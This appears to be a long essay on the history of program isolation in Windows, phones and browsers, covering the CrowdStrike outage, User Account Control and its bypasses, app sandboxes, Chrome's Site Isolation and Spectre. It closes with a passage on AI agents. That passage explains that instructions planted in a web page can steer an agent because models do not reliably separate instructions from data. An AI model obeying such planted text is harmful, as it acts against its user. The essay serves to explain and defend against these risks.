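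Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) is the usual source for the outage's cost. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, modeled the figure five days after the failure. It covers only direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The average loss of $44 million per affected company implies that the outage hit about 123 of the 500. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* attributes $1.94 billion of the total to healthcare and $0.86 billion to air travel. The air travel figure looks low, because Delta Air Lines alone put its loss at about $500 million.

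Microsoft met CrowdStrike and other security companies that September. It gave them a private preview of a replacement for kernel drivers in July 2025, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Windows Security Platform* (2025). Microsoft released the new platform for Windows 11 on November 17, 2026, 28 months after the failure. With it, Windows itself watches files, processes and settings, and passes events to a security product running as an ordinary program. The product can still block an event, but if it crashes, it is much less likely to crash Windows too.

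So far this is optional. Microsoft's *What's next* lists two products due to adopt the platform by the end of 2026 and six more in the first half of 2027, including CrowdStrike's and a preview of Microsoft's own. CrowdStrike's technology chief describes the platform as a way to "augment" protection in the kernel, which suggests the company's drivers will stay. Microsoft's description of the first release also doesn't mention network traffic, which many products monitor from the kernel.

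Microsoft had tried to get security products out of the kernel before, with Windows Vista, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft plans to move security software out of the Windows kernel*. Security companies objected, and European regulators worried about competition because Microsoft was starting to sell its own security software. A critic in BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access* sees the new effort as marketing too, and considers CrowdStrike's design an outlier. The critic may be right that few companies fed frequent updates to a kernel driver so carelessly, but with so many security drivers in the kernel, another company could make a different mistake with the same result.

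### Which disasters lead to change

Disasters led to lasting changes in Windows when people could trace the failure to one company's product, the failure hurt large customers, and a remedy was available.

| Incident | Traceable to one company? | Costly to large customers? | Remedy at hand? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday crashes | Rarely | Yes, but spread over years | NT, for those who could run it | Slow |
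| Chernobyl | No | Mostly not | NT | None in home Windows |
| ILOVEYOU | Yes, through Outlook | Yes | Blocking attachments | About a month |
| Blaster | Yes | Yes | A firewall already in XP | A year |
| CrowdStrike | Yes | Yes | Only in part | 28 months, and optional |

The last column also suggests that the response takes longer when more people have to change their software. Microsoft could change Outlook by itself, but in another case it needed the security companies to rewrite their products. But five cases are very few, and the rule fits them because it was drawn from them.

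It fits the Internet worm of November 1988 badly. That worm spread among Unix machines, which had protected memory, partly by sending an overlong request to a network service, much as Blaster did 15 years later. Muffett, in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, notes that it disabled up to 10 percent of connected computers, or 6,000 of 60,000 (both numbers were rough guesses), a far larger share than CrowdStrike did. Its victims included major universities and military sites. Experts identified the faulty programs within days, and fixes followed almost at once. The US government funded a center to coordinate responses to future attacks, but manufacturers kept shipping computers with powerful network services switched on.

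Defending the rule here would mean adding a fourth condition after the fact. One could argue, perhaps correctly, that much of the faulty code came from the University of California at Berkeley, which had no sales to lose, and that the internet of 1988 carried hardly any business.

In two other exceptions, users got stronger isolation without a disaster that met the conditions. Windows XP gave its users protected memory, and browser makers separated websites more strictly after researchers published the Spectre processor flaw in 2018, before anyone had reported an attack that used it.

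## Administrator accounts and permission prompts

Service Pack 2 reduced the authority of one Windows service, but the owner's account and every program the owner started still had full control of the computer. Windows XP could restrict accounts, but few home users had a restricted one because too many programs failed without full control. Microsoft changed the default in 2007 with User Account Control (UAC), a Windows Vista feature that ran most programs with ordinary rights and asked the user before giving a program more. UAC led developers to write programs that needed fewer rights, but it was never a reliable barrier against malicious programs. In August 2026, Microsoft began releasing a stronger replacement that was off by default.

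### Why home users were administrators

An administrator account can change any part of Windows, read other people's files on the same computer and turn off the antivirus program. A standard account can run programs and change its owner's files and settings, but it can't change the system. Windows NT offered both from 1993. Even so, over 90 percent of Windows users were running as administrators when Vista was new, according to Johansson's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control*.

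Every computer needs at least one administrator, so the Windows setup program made the first account an administrator, and most households never created another. Fathi's 2008 post *User Account Control*, on Microsoft's Engineering Windows 7 blog, reports that 75 percent of machines had a single account with full rights.

Developers worked as administrators too, so they rarely noticed when a program needed more rights than it should. A typical mistake was to save a user's settings in the program's own folder, which everyone on the computer shares. Windows lets administrators write there but blocks standard accounts, so for a standard user the program loses the settings or doesn't start.

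Microsoft made similar mistakes. On Windows XP, a standard user couldn't change the time zone, because Windows treated that as changing the clock. Protecting the clock made sense, since some security systems compare clocks, but the time zone affects only how the computer displays the time. Russinovich, in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control*, says that some companies gave standard accounts to everyone except staff who traveled, and made that exception only because of the time zone restriction.

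Windows 95 helps explain why privilege separation came later than protected memory. Writing 32-bit programs for it had prepared developers for protected memory, but neither Windows 95 nor its successors, Windows 98 and Me, had restricted accounts. Developers of home software therefore couldn't test their programs under such accounts, and the programs wrote files anywhere on the disk. Restricted accounts would have broken many programs that still worked under protected memory.

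A fairly small share of badly written programs was enough to cause trouble. An answer on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, points out that each such program had few users, but many users had at least one. If one program in twenty needed an administrator account, a household using twenty programs picked at random had about a 64 percent chance that at least one would fail on a standard account. The easiest fix was to make every user an administrator.

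Unlike protected memory, restricted accounts also required users to make decisions. People sometimes have a good reason to install a driver or open a firewall port, so Microsoft needed a convenient way to grant administrator rights for such tasks before it could take those rights away from everyday programs.

### How User Account Control worked

On Vista, the first account was still an administrator, but its programs normally ran without administrator rights. Russinovich, a Microsoft engineer, describes the process:

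1. **Signing in.** Windows creates two tokens for the user. A token is the kernel's record of whom a process is running for and what it may do. One token carries full administrator rights. The other keeps only five minor privileges, such as shutting down the computer and changing the time zone. Programs start with the limited token.
2. **The request.** A program that needs more rights declares this in its manifest, a short description that comes with the program. Old programs have no such declaration, so Windows also guesses. If a file has "setup", "install" or "update" in its name, for instance, Windows assumes that it is an installer and needs administrator rights.
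3. **The isolated prompt.** Windows takes a picture of the screen, dims it and switches to a separate desktop that ordinary programs can't reach, with the dimmed picture as its background. There it shows the program's name and, if the publisher has digitally signed the program, the publisher's name. A malicious program can't draw over the prompt or click its buttons.
4. **The decision.** If the user clicks Continue, Windows starts the program with the full token. Microsoft's term for this is elevation. If the user refuses, Windows doesn't start the program and reports an error to whatever tried to launch it.

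People with standard accounts saw a similar prompt, but it required an administrator's password. A parent could give a child a standard account and enter the password to approve a new game.

The user approved a whole program rather than a single action, and the program kept its extra rights until it closed. The prompt identified the file about to run but didn't describe what it would do.

Microsoft also had to keep old programs working without prompts. When an old program tried to create a settings file in the Windows folder, Vista put the file in the user's private folder and let the program continue as if it had succeeded. The next time the program looked for the file, Windows checked the private folder first. This resembles the walled-off spaces that Windows NT and Mac OS X created for older software, but for files instead of memory. Vista didn't redirect changes to executable files, so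 a program still couldn't update itself from a standard account.

### Fewer programs asked for administrator rights

Microsoft collected data on UAC from customers who had agreed to send it. Fathi, the vice president in charge of the core of Windows, published the results while the company was building Windows 7:

| Measure | Early Vista | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Different programs and tasks that raised prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 (August 2008) |
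| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% (Service Pack 1) |
| Windows' own components among the 50 most frequent sources | 17 | 29 (Service Pack 1) |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% (Service Pack 1) |

A session lasted from signing in to signing out, up to a maximum of 24 hours. The number of programs and tasks raising prompts fell by 78 percent. Developers probably weren't responsible for all of that drop, because the count included installers, and people install most of their software when a computer is new, as many Vista machines were in the first months. Fathi makes the same point about the fall in sessions with prompts.

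The list of the 50 most frequent sources of prompts is better evidence that developers changed their programs. Microsoft removed some of Windows' own prompts in Service Pack 1, yet Windows' share of the list grew afterward because other companies had reduced their prompts faster.

Microsoft intended this. Johansson, a security engineer who had written a book about Vista, says that UAC's main purpose was to get more people running as standard users, so that developers would have to write programs for them. The prompts also named any program that needlessly required full control each time it started, so annoyed customers knew whom to complain to.

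### Users who learned to click yes

The same prompts taught people to approve things without reading them. Fathi worried that Vista's users were answering "out of habit". This problem, now called approval fatigue, gets worse as people see more requests, most of them harmless. It is a concern again with AI agents that ask before they act.

The approval rates alone don't show whether users read the prompts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts come from malicious programs. A perfectly careful user refuses those 10 and approves the rest, an approval rate of 99 percent. A user who approves 89 percent at random has a lower approval rate but lets about nine of the 10 malicious programs through.

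In a laboratory study, only 13 percent of participants could give a specific reason for a Vista prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. With new designs for Windows 7, 83 percent could explain the prompt. The difference suggests that bad wording caused much of the problem, although people in a laboratory know someone is watching and probably pay more attention than they would at home.

Johansson hoped that users would think harder about each prompt once there were fewer of them. In Fathi's data, the approval rate rose by two percentage points as prompts became rarer. This doesn't support Johansson's idea, but the change is too small to refute it, especially since the mix of prompts had also changed.

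Some device makers and shops encouraged people to bypass permission prompts. Johansson mentions device manuals that told buyers to dismiss the security warning, and shops that sold Vista computers with UAC already turned off.

### Windows 7 asked less often

Vista in effect let users keep all the prompts or turn them all off. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes four settings in Windows 7. Users could get a prompt for every system change, as in Vista, or only when a program from outside Windows tried to make a change. They could also limit prompts to those programs and show them without the isolated desktop, or turn UAC off.

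Under the new default, Windows asked the user before giving administrator rights to an outside program, but it could give them to one of its own tools without asking when the user opened the tool to change a setting. The tool had to carry the Windows digital signature, sit in a folder that standard users couldn't change, and be marked as eligible by Microsoft. Before the release, Microsoft promised 29 percent fewer prompts, according to Computerworld.

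*Update on UAC*, a February 2009 post by the Microsoft executive DeVaan, explains how the company tested the new default. Half of a group of ordinary users got it, and the other half got Vista's setting. People became irritated when they saw more than two prompts in a session. They saw that many in about 15 percent of sessions with Vista's setting and 4 percent with the new one. Microsoft found no meaningful difference between the two groups in how many computers picked up malicious software.

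That last result supports the new default but shows little about whether UAC itself worked, because both groups still saw a prompt when a program from outside Windows requested administrator rights. DeVaan doesn't give the size of the groups, and a small test could easily miss a difference in something as uncommon as an infection. He adds that cleverly written malware avoids anything that needs elevation.

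In the test version of Windows 7, a program could turn UAC off without the user seeing a prompt. Many commenters on his post asked for a prompt on that one setting, and Microsoft added it before the release.

Microsoft also refused a popular request to let users list programs that Windows should always elevate without asking. Russinovich argues in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that developers would then have their installers add their programs to the list instead of fixing them. Microsoft was willing to make its own tools less annoying, but it wanted other companies to stay under pressure to fix their programs.

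### Why the prompt was not a security boundary

Microsoft's engineers didn't consider the prompt a barrier against malicious programs, though most users did. In 2007 Russinovich called elevations "conveniences and not security boundaries", and DeVaan repeated the point two years later. A security boundary is a barrier that nothing crosses unless the system's rules allow it. Separate user accounts form such a boundary, because Windows doesn't let one standard user open another's private files without permission.

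Microsoft had originally intended elevation to be a boundary as well. Russinovich says the company dropped that goal for the sake of usability and compatibility. The main weakness was that a program with full rights and a program with limited rights both ran under the same user's account and shared that user's settings. This made several attacks possible:

- A malicious program with ordinary rights adds an extension to the user's settings. Later the user elevates a trustworthy program and opens its File Open window, which loads the extension. The malicious code now has administrator rights.
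- A malicious program waits until the user starts an unsigned installer called Setup.exe, then swaps the file for its own. The user sees the expected name and approves it.
- On Windows 7, a malicious program inserts its code into Explorer, the Windows file manager, and uses Explorer's ability to make some system changes without a prompt.

Separating the settings would have stopped the extension, but people expected their preferences and add-ons to work in elevated programs too. Russinovich argued that the new default in Windows 7 was no less secure than Vista's, since malicious programs could already get around the prompts. Vista's prompts could fail, as he said, but they still made silent attacks harder. Google Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, says most routes to administrator rights on Vista showed the user a prompt.

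Because elevation wasn't a boundary, Microsoft didn't treat ways around it as urgent flaws. A public collection lists 81 of them, and some still worked on Windows 11 in January 2026, according to Google Project Zero. Microsoft has conceded that the features "did not fully live up to expectations".

UAC was still better than what XP users had. Much of the malware of the time, like legitimate programs, was written to run with administrator rights and broke without them. Anyone who wanted a real boundary could work in a standard account and switch to a separate administrator account when necessary, but Russinovich expected that most people who had to do this would switch to the administrator account once and stay there.

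### Administrator protection in Windows 11

Microsoft's replacement switches between accounts automatically. *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (Microsoft, 2025) explains that when a user approves a request, Windows runs the program under a hidden administrator account linked to the user's own. The hidden account has its own settings and folders, so a malicious extension in the user's settings no longer reaches the approved program.

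| | UAC since Windows 7 | Administrator protection |
|---|---|---|
| Account for elevated programs | The user's own | A hidden, separate one |
| Administrator token | Created at sign-in | Created for each approved request, then destroyed |
| Windows' own tools | Often elevated without a prompt | Always need approval |
| Usual way to approve | A click | Face, fingerprint or PIN |

The separate account also causes problems. A document saved from an elevated program goes by default into the hidden account's Documents folder, where the user may not find it later. A dark theme chosen in Notepad doesn't carry over when Notepad runs elevated. Microsoft didn't support running Visual Studio, its tool for programmers, elevated under the new system, because some features could fail. Users may also see more prompts, since Windows' own tools need approval again. Asking for a fingerprint might make people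 pause, but it could equally become another habit.

In May 2025 Microsoft wrote that it aimed to turn the feature on by default "very soon". It invited a Google Project Zero researcher to examine a test version, and he found nine ways to gain administrator rights without a prompt, all of which Microsoft fixed. In the one he describes in detail, five behaviors of Windows combined to let a malicious program control what a program with administrator rights used as its C: drive.

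Microsoft included the feature in an optional update in October 2025 but had disabled it by December 1. Google Project Zero attributes this to an application compatibility problem, probably unrelated to the nine flaws, while Microsoft called it a reliability issue. In 2026 Microsoft brought the feature back in test versions, still off by default. Windows Report's *KB5079492 (Dev) & KB5079491 (Beta) Bring Administrator Protection Toggle* describes a new switch in Settings that let testers turn it on without corporate management tools.

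The general release began on August 27, 2026, with the feature off by default. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) lists the Home edition of Windows 11 as supported, but labels the switch in Windows' security settings a preview. So a household that changes nothing still has the arrangement Microsoft introduced with Windows 7 in 2009.

Microsoft has also lowered its claims. In 2025 it described the separate account as "making elevation a security boundary". Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026) describes the same feature as "not classified as a formal security boundary". The change matters because Google Project Zero's researcher had expected Microsoft to fix silent bypasses of a real boundary as security flaws. He thought the feature would improve security if Microsoft turned it on by default, but he wished the company had done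 something bolder than make small changes to UAC. He suspected it hadn't because of old programs.

### Mac OS X and Linux

Mac OS X and Linux had less of this trouble because they inherited Unix's accounts. On Mac OS X, the first account could administer the computer, but the programs it ran did not have full control, and the system asked for a password before making protected changes. Ubuntu, a version of Linux popular on home PCs, worked much the same way from 2004.

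Unix developers had written for ordinary accounts since the 1970s, so few of their programs relied on full control. Apple's developers had to revise their old Macintosh programs for Mac OS X anyway, and could adapt them to restricted accounts at the same time. Microsoft's Windows XP already had far more programs that relied on administrator access. In a textbook quoted in the Stack Exchange discussion, Ross Anderson described Vista as an attempt to get back to roughly where shared computers had been in the 1970s.

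Mac and Linux users could approve requests out of habit too. Typing a password takes longer than clicking Continue, but a person who wants to install a program will usually type it.

### Programs could still read the user's files

None of these systems would have stopped the letter-writing program in the earlier example from stealing the accounts file, because it could copy the file without administrator rights and without triggering a prompt. Running the program from a standard user account would protect the file only if it belonged to another family member with a separate user account.

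Microsoft's engineers acknowledged this. Johansson wrote that UAC could not stop criminals from stealing personal data, because any program a user runs can read that user's data, whatever privileges the program has. Russinovich added that a malicious program with standard rights could delete all the user's files, run whenever the user signed in, and add the computer to a network controlled by criminals. Households usually valued their photographs and tax records more than Windows, which they could reinstall.

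Vista restricted Internet Explorer further by normally running it at a lower level of trust than other programs. An attacker who took over the browser couldn't change most of the user's files or settings, but could still read the user's documents because the restriction covered only writing.

Apple began to close this gap on the Mac in 2019, when macOS Catalina started requiring the user's permission before a program could read the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folders. On Windows, ordinary programs still had broad freedom within the user's account. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) acknowledges that users increasingly saw programs override their settings or install other software without their consent.

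Phones avoided much of the problem by giving each app its own storage. The Stack Exchange answer argues that nobody could simply add the same rule to a PC, where people routinely open one file in several programs and use tools that automate or inspect other programs. A strict wall around each program would stop the thief from reading the accounts, but it would also hinder a user who wanted to paste last month's figures into a letter.

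## Why phones and web browsers adopted isolation sooner

Phones have isolated programs from one another since 2008, when Google and Apple opened their phones to outside apps, while desktop computers still mostly lack this protection. Google released its Chrome browser the same year, and it confined web pages to restricted processes at launch. These products faced the same kinds of bugs and thieves as desktop computers, and some used the same kernels, so comparing them with PCs helps test explanations for the PC's long delay. Firefox is also a useful comparison because it took about eight years to adopt a design that Chrome had from the start.

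### A user account for every app

Android runs on the Linux kernel, which already kept different people's accounts apart. Google used this feature to separate programs. *Application Sandbox*, a guide from the Android Open Source Project, explains that each app gets its own process, a private folder and a user ID, which is an account number the kernel uses to decide what the app may open. *Google Android* (2009), an early review of the system's security, describes the same arrangement.

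Suppose the letter-writing program from the earlier example has user ID 10001 and the accounts program has 10002. The letter-writing program tries to open the accounts file in the other program's private folder. The kernel compares the program's ID with the file owner's ID and denies access because they differ, whereas the Windows XP kernel would have opened the file.

According to *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), Android's main difference from desktop systems is that it does not treat a program as if it were the user.

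People still need to move data between apps. To share a photo on Android, the first app offers it, the user picks a destination from a menu, and the second app accepts it. Android gives the second app access to only that photo. Mayrhofer and colleagues prefer this kind of choice to frequent yes-or-no prompts, which lead to approval fatigue.

Android's isolation was incomplete at first. Memory cards often used an old format that couldn't record who owned a file, and an app with permission to use shared storage could read almost everything the user kept there. Google began to restrict this access in Android 10, in 2019, but it applied the rule gradually and let developers temporarily opt out. By then Android also had old apps to support, but they delayed only improvements to the isolation, because every app had had a private folder from the start.

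### The iPhone's first year

The iPhone went on sale on June 29, 2007, with hardly any isolation between its programs. Three weeks later, Miller, Honoroff and Mason (2007), in *Security Evaluation of Apple’s iPhone*, reported that every important process ran with an administrator's powers. They built a web page that took over the phone's browser and sent them the owner's text messages, contacts and call history. Apple had relied mainly on limiting the number of programs exposed to attack, and it allowed no outside apps. Miller and colleagues advised Apple to run programs under an ordinary account and prevent each one from accessing the others' data.

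Apple made the first of these changes in early 2008, when an update moved most of the major apps to an account called "mobile". The apps shared that account, so an attacker who took over one app could still reach the others' data, as Cult of Mac reported.

The second change came in July 2008, when version 2.0 of the phone's software introduced the App Store and Apple put each third-party app in a sandbox, a restricted environment with its own folder. According to Apple's *About the security content of iPhone v2.1*, a flaw in the sandbox sometimes let one app read another's files. Apple fixed it in September.

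Apple's method differs from Google's. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* explains that all third-party apps still run under the same user account, "mobile", so the kernel can't separate them by account. Sandbox rules instead confine each app to its own folder. An app that needs more, such as access to iCloud, must carry an entitlement, a permission in its digital signature that the app can't change.

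The iPhone ran a stripped-down version of Mac OS X. By the end of 2008, Apple was confining every outside app on the phone while letting most Mac programs read all of the user's files. Lack of skill or of a suitable kernel can't explain that difference.

### What phones had that PCs lacked

No approved iPhone apps existed before July 2008, so the sandbox couldn't break any. Developers encountered its limits while writing the first versions of their apps, when adapting was easiest. The same was true for Android app developers.

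Phones seem to have adopted isolation quickly partly because the comparison starts with the iPhone and Android. Earlier phones also ran third-party programs, and on Palm's Treo, sold from 2002, any program could read another's data. Phone owners got isolation about six years after the Treo's release, by buying a different kind of phone and leaving their old programs behind, which PC owners were much less willing to do.

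Apple also had unusual control over developers. It reviewed every app, and in most countries it still lets people install apps only from its own store. But Google isolated Android apps without controlling the only store. It let people install apps from any source, and Android's security model didn't depend on anyone checking them first.

Google set the rules for Android phones. Android Open Source Project's *9.2. UID and Process Isolation* says manufacturers "MUST support" a separate user ID and process for each app. A manufacturer that ignores the rule can't market its device as Android. Developers who avoided Google's store still couldn't avoid the sandbox, because the phone enforced it.

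Developers accepted these limits because they had no other practical way to put an app on those phones. The lack of an alternative probably mattered a great deal, but no equally popular phone offered developers full access, so nobody knows how many would have preferred it.

### How Chrome split the browser in 2008

A web browser runs programs written by strangers, because most pages contain scripts. In early 2008 the major browsers ran all their pages in one process, with most or all of the user's permissions. One bad page could crash the whole browser, and an attacker who found a bug in the code that displayed pages could often install software or read the user's files.

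Google released Chrome that September with two main kinds of process. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes a privileged browser process that handles files, passwords and the network. Restricted page processes, roughly one per tab, read the page, run its scripts and turn the result into a picture. A page process that needs something from the disk or the network must request it from the browser process.

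The browser process doesn't decode even the small icon beside a page's title, because attackers often exploit bugs in image decoders. It downloads the file and sends it to a page process, which returns a plain grid of colored dots. If the icon contains an attack, the attacker gets control of a process that can't open the user's files.

To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues took the flaws disclosed in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari over the previous year and worked out which part of Chrome each would have been in. Of the 54 flaws that let attackers run their own code, 38 would have been inside the sandbox. The estimate assumes that the sandbox has no holes, but it suggests that splitting the browser in two could contain about 70 percent of the worst flaws.

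Chrome did have to support the existing web. Google's engineers visited the 500 most popular sites and fixed whatever didn't work. They could do this because websites had never had direct access to the browser's internals. A site supplied text, images and scripts, and worked the same way whichever process displayed them.

Plug-ins, such as the Flash player for videos and games, did depend on direct access. Chrome put them in separate processes but by default let them run with the user's full authority. It also didn't fully isolate websites from each other, so an attacker who took over the process running one page could still steal the login details of other sites. Research browsers had separated sites more strictly, but this broke some of them.

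### Firefox waited for its add-ons

By July 2009, Firefox's developers had a working prototype that ran web pages in a separate process, according to Slashdot's *Firefox To Get Multi-Process Browsing* (2009). The project, called Electrolysis, first reached ordinary users seven years later.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2009 | First prototype |
| 2011 | Mozilla, which makes Firefox, pauses the project |
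| 2013 | Work resumes |
| August 2015 | Mozilla announces the end of the old kind of add-on |
| August 2016 | Firefox 48 gives a page process to 1 percent of eligible users, and then to more |
| June 2017 | Firefox 54 starts to use several page processes |
| November 2017 | Firefox 57 drops the old add-ons |

The main obstacle was add-ons, small programs that changed how Firefox looked or worked. Mozilla's *The Future of Developing Firefox Add-ons* (2015) explains that add-ons had "complete access to Firefox's internal implementation". Some edited Firefox's code by searching it for particular text, so even a change to the layout of a line could break them. Macintosh extensions had caused Apple much the same trouble.

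Suppose an add-on enlarges small text on web pages. In the old Firefox, it changed the page directly, as if the page were its own data. Once Firefox moved web pages into a separate process, the add-on had to send a message to that process and wait for a reply, so its developer had to rewrite it.

Mozilla first tried to keep the old add-ons working. It built stand-ins that add-ons could use as if they were the page itself, but that passed each request to the other process. The stand-ins were slow because the processes had to stop and wait for each other, and some requests didn't work at all. Mozilla decided to replace the old system with WebExtensions, a more limited set of approved routines, much like Chrome's.

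The announcement infuriated many users and drew 471 comments. Several people wrote that add-ons were their only reason for using Firefox. One developer pointed out that his add-ons needed features that even Mozilla's earlier approved routines had never offered.

Mozilla moved Firefox users to a separate process for web pages in stages, based on their add-ons. Mozilla's *Electrolysis* shows that people with no add-ons got it first. Later releases included people with compatible add-ons, while everyone else kept the old single process. Firefox 57 ended this arrangement by dropping support for the old add-ons.

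Memory was a smaller obstacle. Mozilla's *The "Why" of Electrolysis* (2016) puts the extra memory at 10 to 20 percent and says that Firefox still used half as much as Chrome. Those figures are for a version that ran all web pages in a single process, which Mozilla chose partly to save memory. Memory may have been a better reason for delay in 2011, when computers had less of it.

How deeply a browser's old add-ons reached into it seems to have mattered more than how many there were. Internet Explorer had many add-ons, yet Microsoft released a test version with several processes in early 2008, before Chrome. Microsoft could put toolbars and similar add-ons in the same process as the page they worked on, so the add-ons kept their direct access to it. Firefox's add-ons often reached into both the page and the browser's own windows, so separating the two was likely to break the add-ons.

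### Spectre and the separation of websites

In January 2018, researchers published Spectre, an attack on a basic feature of modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on it early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results but leaves traces that a script can measure. A malicious web page could use it like this:

1. The page's script asks for item 5,000 in a list of 100 items. The browser's code checks the request against the length of the list.
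2. The check has passed many times before, so the processor guesses that it will pass again. It reads the byte at that position, which might be part of a password for another site.
3. The script has arranged for the value of that byte to decide which of 256 places in memory the processor reads next. The processor copies that place into its cache, a small, fast store.
4. The check fails and the processor discards its work, but the copy stays in the cache. The script times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fastest one reveals the value of the byte.

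The attack doesn't require a bug in the browser, and the page tables don't stop it because both sites' data are in the same process. Browser makers could make the browser's clocks less precise so that scripts couldn't time the reads, but attackers had ways around that. Keeping each site's data out of other sites' processes was a more reliable defense.

Google was already building this under the name Site Isolation. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes a five-year effort in which about 350 people added or changed some 450,000 lines of code. The hardest part was handling pages that contain other pages, such as a news article with advertisements from four companies. That article now needed five processes, and even searching for a word on the page had to work across all of them.

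Google turned Site Isolation on for desktop users in mid-2018. The project predated Spectre, but Reis and colleagues say that Spectre made the work more urgent. It also made the extra memory that isolation uses easier to justify. The Chrome team had already isolated extensions and let companies isolate chosen sites, so Spectre probably brought full isolation forward by months rather than years.

To measure the cost, the team compared two equal groups of Chrome users on Windows over two weeks in October 2018, one with Site Isolation and one without:

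| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Page processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Memory for each page process, median | 87 MB | 42 MB |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total browser memory, heaviest 1 percent of use | 5,777 MB or more | 6,274 MB or more |

Total memory rose by 9 to 13 percent across the range of users. The number of processes rose much more, but each process was smaller because it did less work. Pages took at most 2.25 percent longer to show their first content, although going back to an earlier page could take 28 percent longer. In a laboratory test, one page that needed ten processes used 89 percent more memory. The figures from ordinary users are the better guide, because few people open that page with nothing else running.

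The median increase in memory use was 75 megabytes, which cost less than a dollar at 2018 prices, compared with $240 for the extra memory for Windows NT in 1995. Google also recovered some speed because it could now remove other defenses against Spectre that slowed certain scripts by up to 15 percent. Memory still mattered on phones, where Chrome first isolated only the sites people log into, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*.

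Old websites also limited how strict Chrome could be. Chrome tries to keep one site's private data files out of another site's process, but many sites label their files wrongly. Blocking by label alone would have stopped 20 percent of the responses Chrome checked, so it also looks at the start of each file to confirm its type. This reduced the share blocked to below 1 percent, though some private data can still get through.

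Mozilla turned on its own Site Isolation for all users of Firefox 95 in December 2021, according to MacRumors' *Firefox 95 Brings Security, Performance, and Efficiency Improvements to Mac* (2021). That was three and a half years after Chrome, whereas Firefox had been nine years behind Chrome in giving everyone separate page processes. The old add-ons were gone by 2018, which probably helped, but Mozilla also had years of experience with multiple processes by then.

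### Sandboxes on the desktop

Apple and Microsoft both tried to apply the phone's rules to desktop computers. Apple opened the Mac App Store in 2011, and from June 2012 it required new apps there to use a sandbox. Mac developers could still sell their programs elsewhere, and some did because their programs opened files all over the disk and ran other tools, which a sandbox restricts. Panic took its web-design program Coda out of the store in 2014 because of the sandbox. Bare Bones Software removed its text editor BBEdit the same year and returned in 2019 with a sandboxed version.

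Microsoft introduced sandboxed store apps with Windows 8 in October 2012. Developers had to write them with a new set of routines, while their existing programs still ran on the same computers outside the sandbox. A company with a successful Windows program had little to gain from rewriting it.

Microsoft also sold Windows RT, a version for tablets that ran only store apps and a few of Microsoft's own programs. Like the iPhone, it had no old third-party programs to support, and developers had to use the sandbox. But people who bought Windows usually wanted to run existing Windows programs, and the store had few good replacements. In July 2013 Microsoft took a $900 million charge on its Surface RT tablets. It later allowed ordinary desktop programs into its store without requiring the sandbox.

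In 2026 most desktop programs still have broad access to their user's files. Apple doesn't require a sandbox for Mac programs sold outside its store, although they need the user's permission to read certain folders. Microsoft began testing a sandbox for ordinary desktop programs in 2023, but developers must opt in.

Many households have gained some isolation because they now bank, email and write letters on websites. The browser isolates those sites from one another, unless an AI agent built into it works across them. As with phones, people got isolation by moving to new software rather than waiting for someone to restrict the old software.

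### Which conditions made adoption fast?

| Case | Time until isolation was the default | Old software that needed direct access | Could developers avoid the limits and keep their users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps | None | None | No |
| iPhone apps | A year after launch, but none after outside apps arrived | None | No |
| Chrome's page processes | None | Plug-ins, which Chrome exempted | No |
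| Firefox's page processes | About 8 years from the prototype | Thousands of add-ons | Yes, until 2017 |
| Chrome's Site Isolation | About 5 years of work | Some extensions | No |
| Mac programs | Still not the default | Many | Yes, by selling outside the store |
| Windows programs | Still not the default | Many | Yes, by writing ordinary programs |

Platforms adopted isolation fastest when little or no old software needed direct access and developers couldn't avoid the new limits without losing their users. These two conditions usually occur together, because a company with a new product has no old programs to keep working and is free to set strict rules. Phones met both conditions, so we can't tell from them which mattered more.

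Other cases offer limited further evidence. Mozilla always had complete control of Firefox and could have dropped the old add-ons in 2010, but it waited because it didn't want to lose them or their users. Control therefore doesn't bring isolation quickly when isolation would break something customers value. The Mac App Store shows that a strict rule achieves little when developers can sell the same program without following it. Windows RT met both conditions but failed because too few people wanted it. The iPhone could do without old programs because it offered buyers something they couldn't get from a PC.

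The phones and browsers also had advantages that the home computers of 1990 lacked. They ran on processors that already had the necessary circuits, and their makers could build on operating systems that isolated processes. So these cases don't show how quickly a company would have adopted isolation if it had also needed to pay for new hardware.

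## What isolation means for an AI agent

An operating system treats an AI agent as an ordinary program, so the kind of sandbox that confines a phone app can also confine an agent. The sandbox can block access to certain folders or websites, but it can't distinguish actions the user asked for from actions prompted by a stranger's web page, because both can lead to the same requests. Agents therefore also need an internal boundary between instructions to follow and text to use only as information. Language models don't reliably separate the two. Researchers have built a system that does, but agents that use it complete fewer ordinary tasks.

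### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent adds a runtime, which is conventional software that supplies the model with text and carries out its requests. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe the loop that such agents share. Suppose a user types "Find the cheapest washing machine at these three shops and note the price in my accounts":

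1. The runtime puts together the context, which is all the text the model will receive. It includes standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions and the user's request.
2. The runtime sends the context to the model, which replies with a request for a tool, such as one that opens the first shop's web page.
3. The runtime reads the request and runs the tool.
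4. It adds the result, here the text of the page, to the end of the context and sends everything back to the model.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model gives a final answer or the runtime reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

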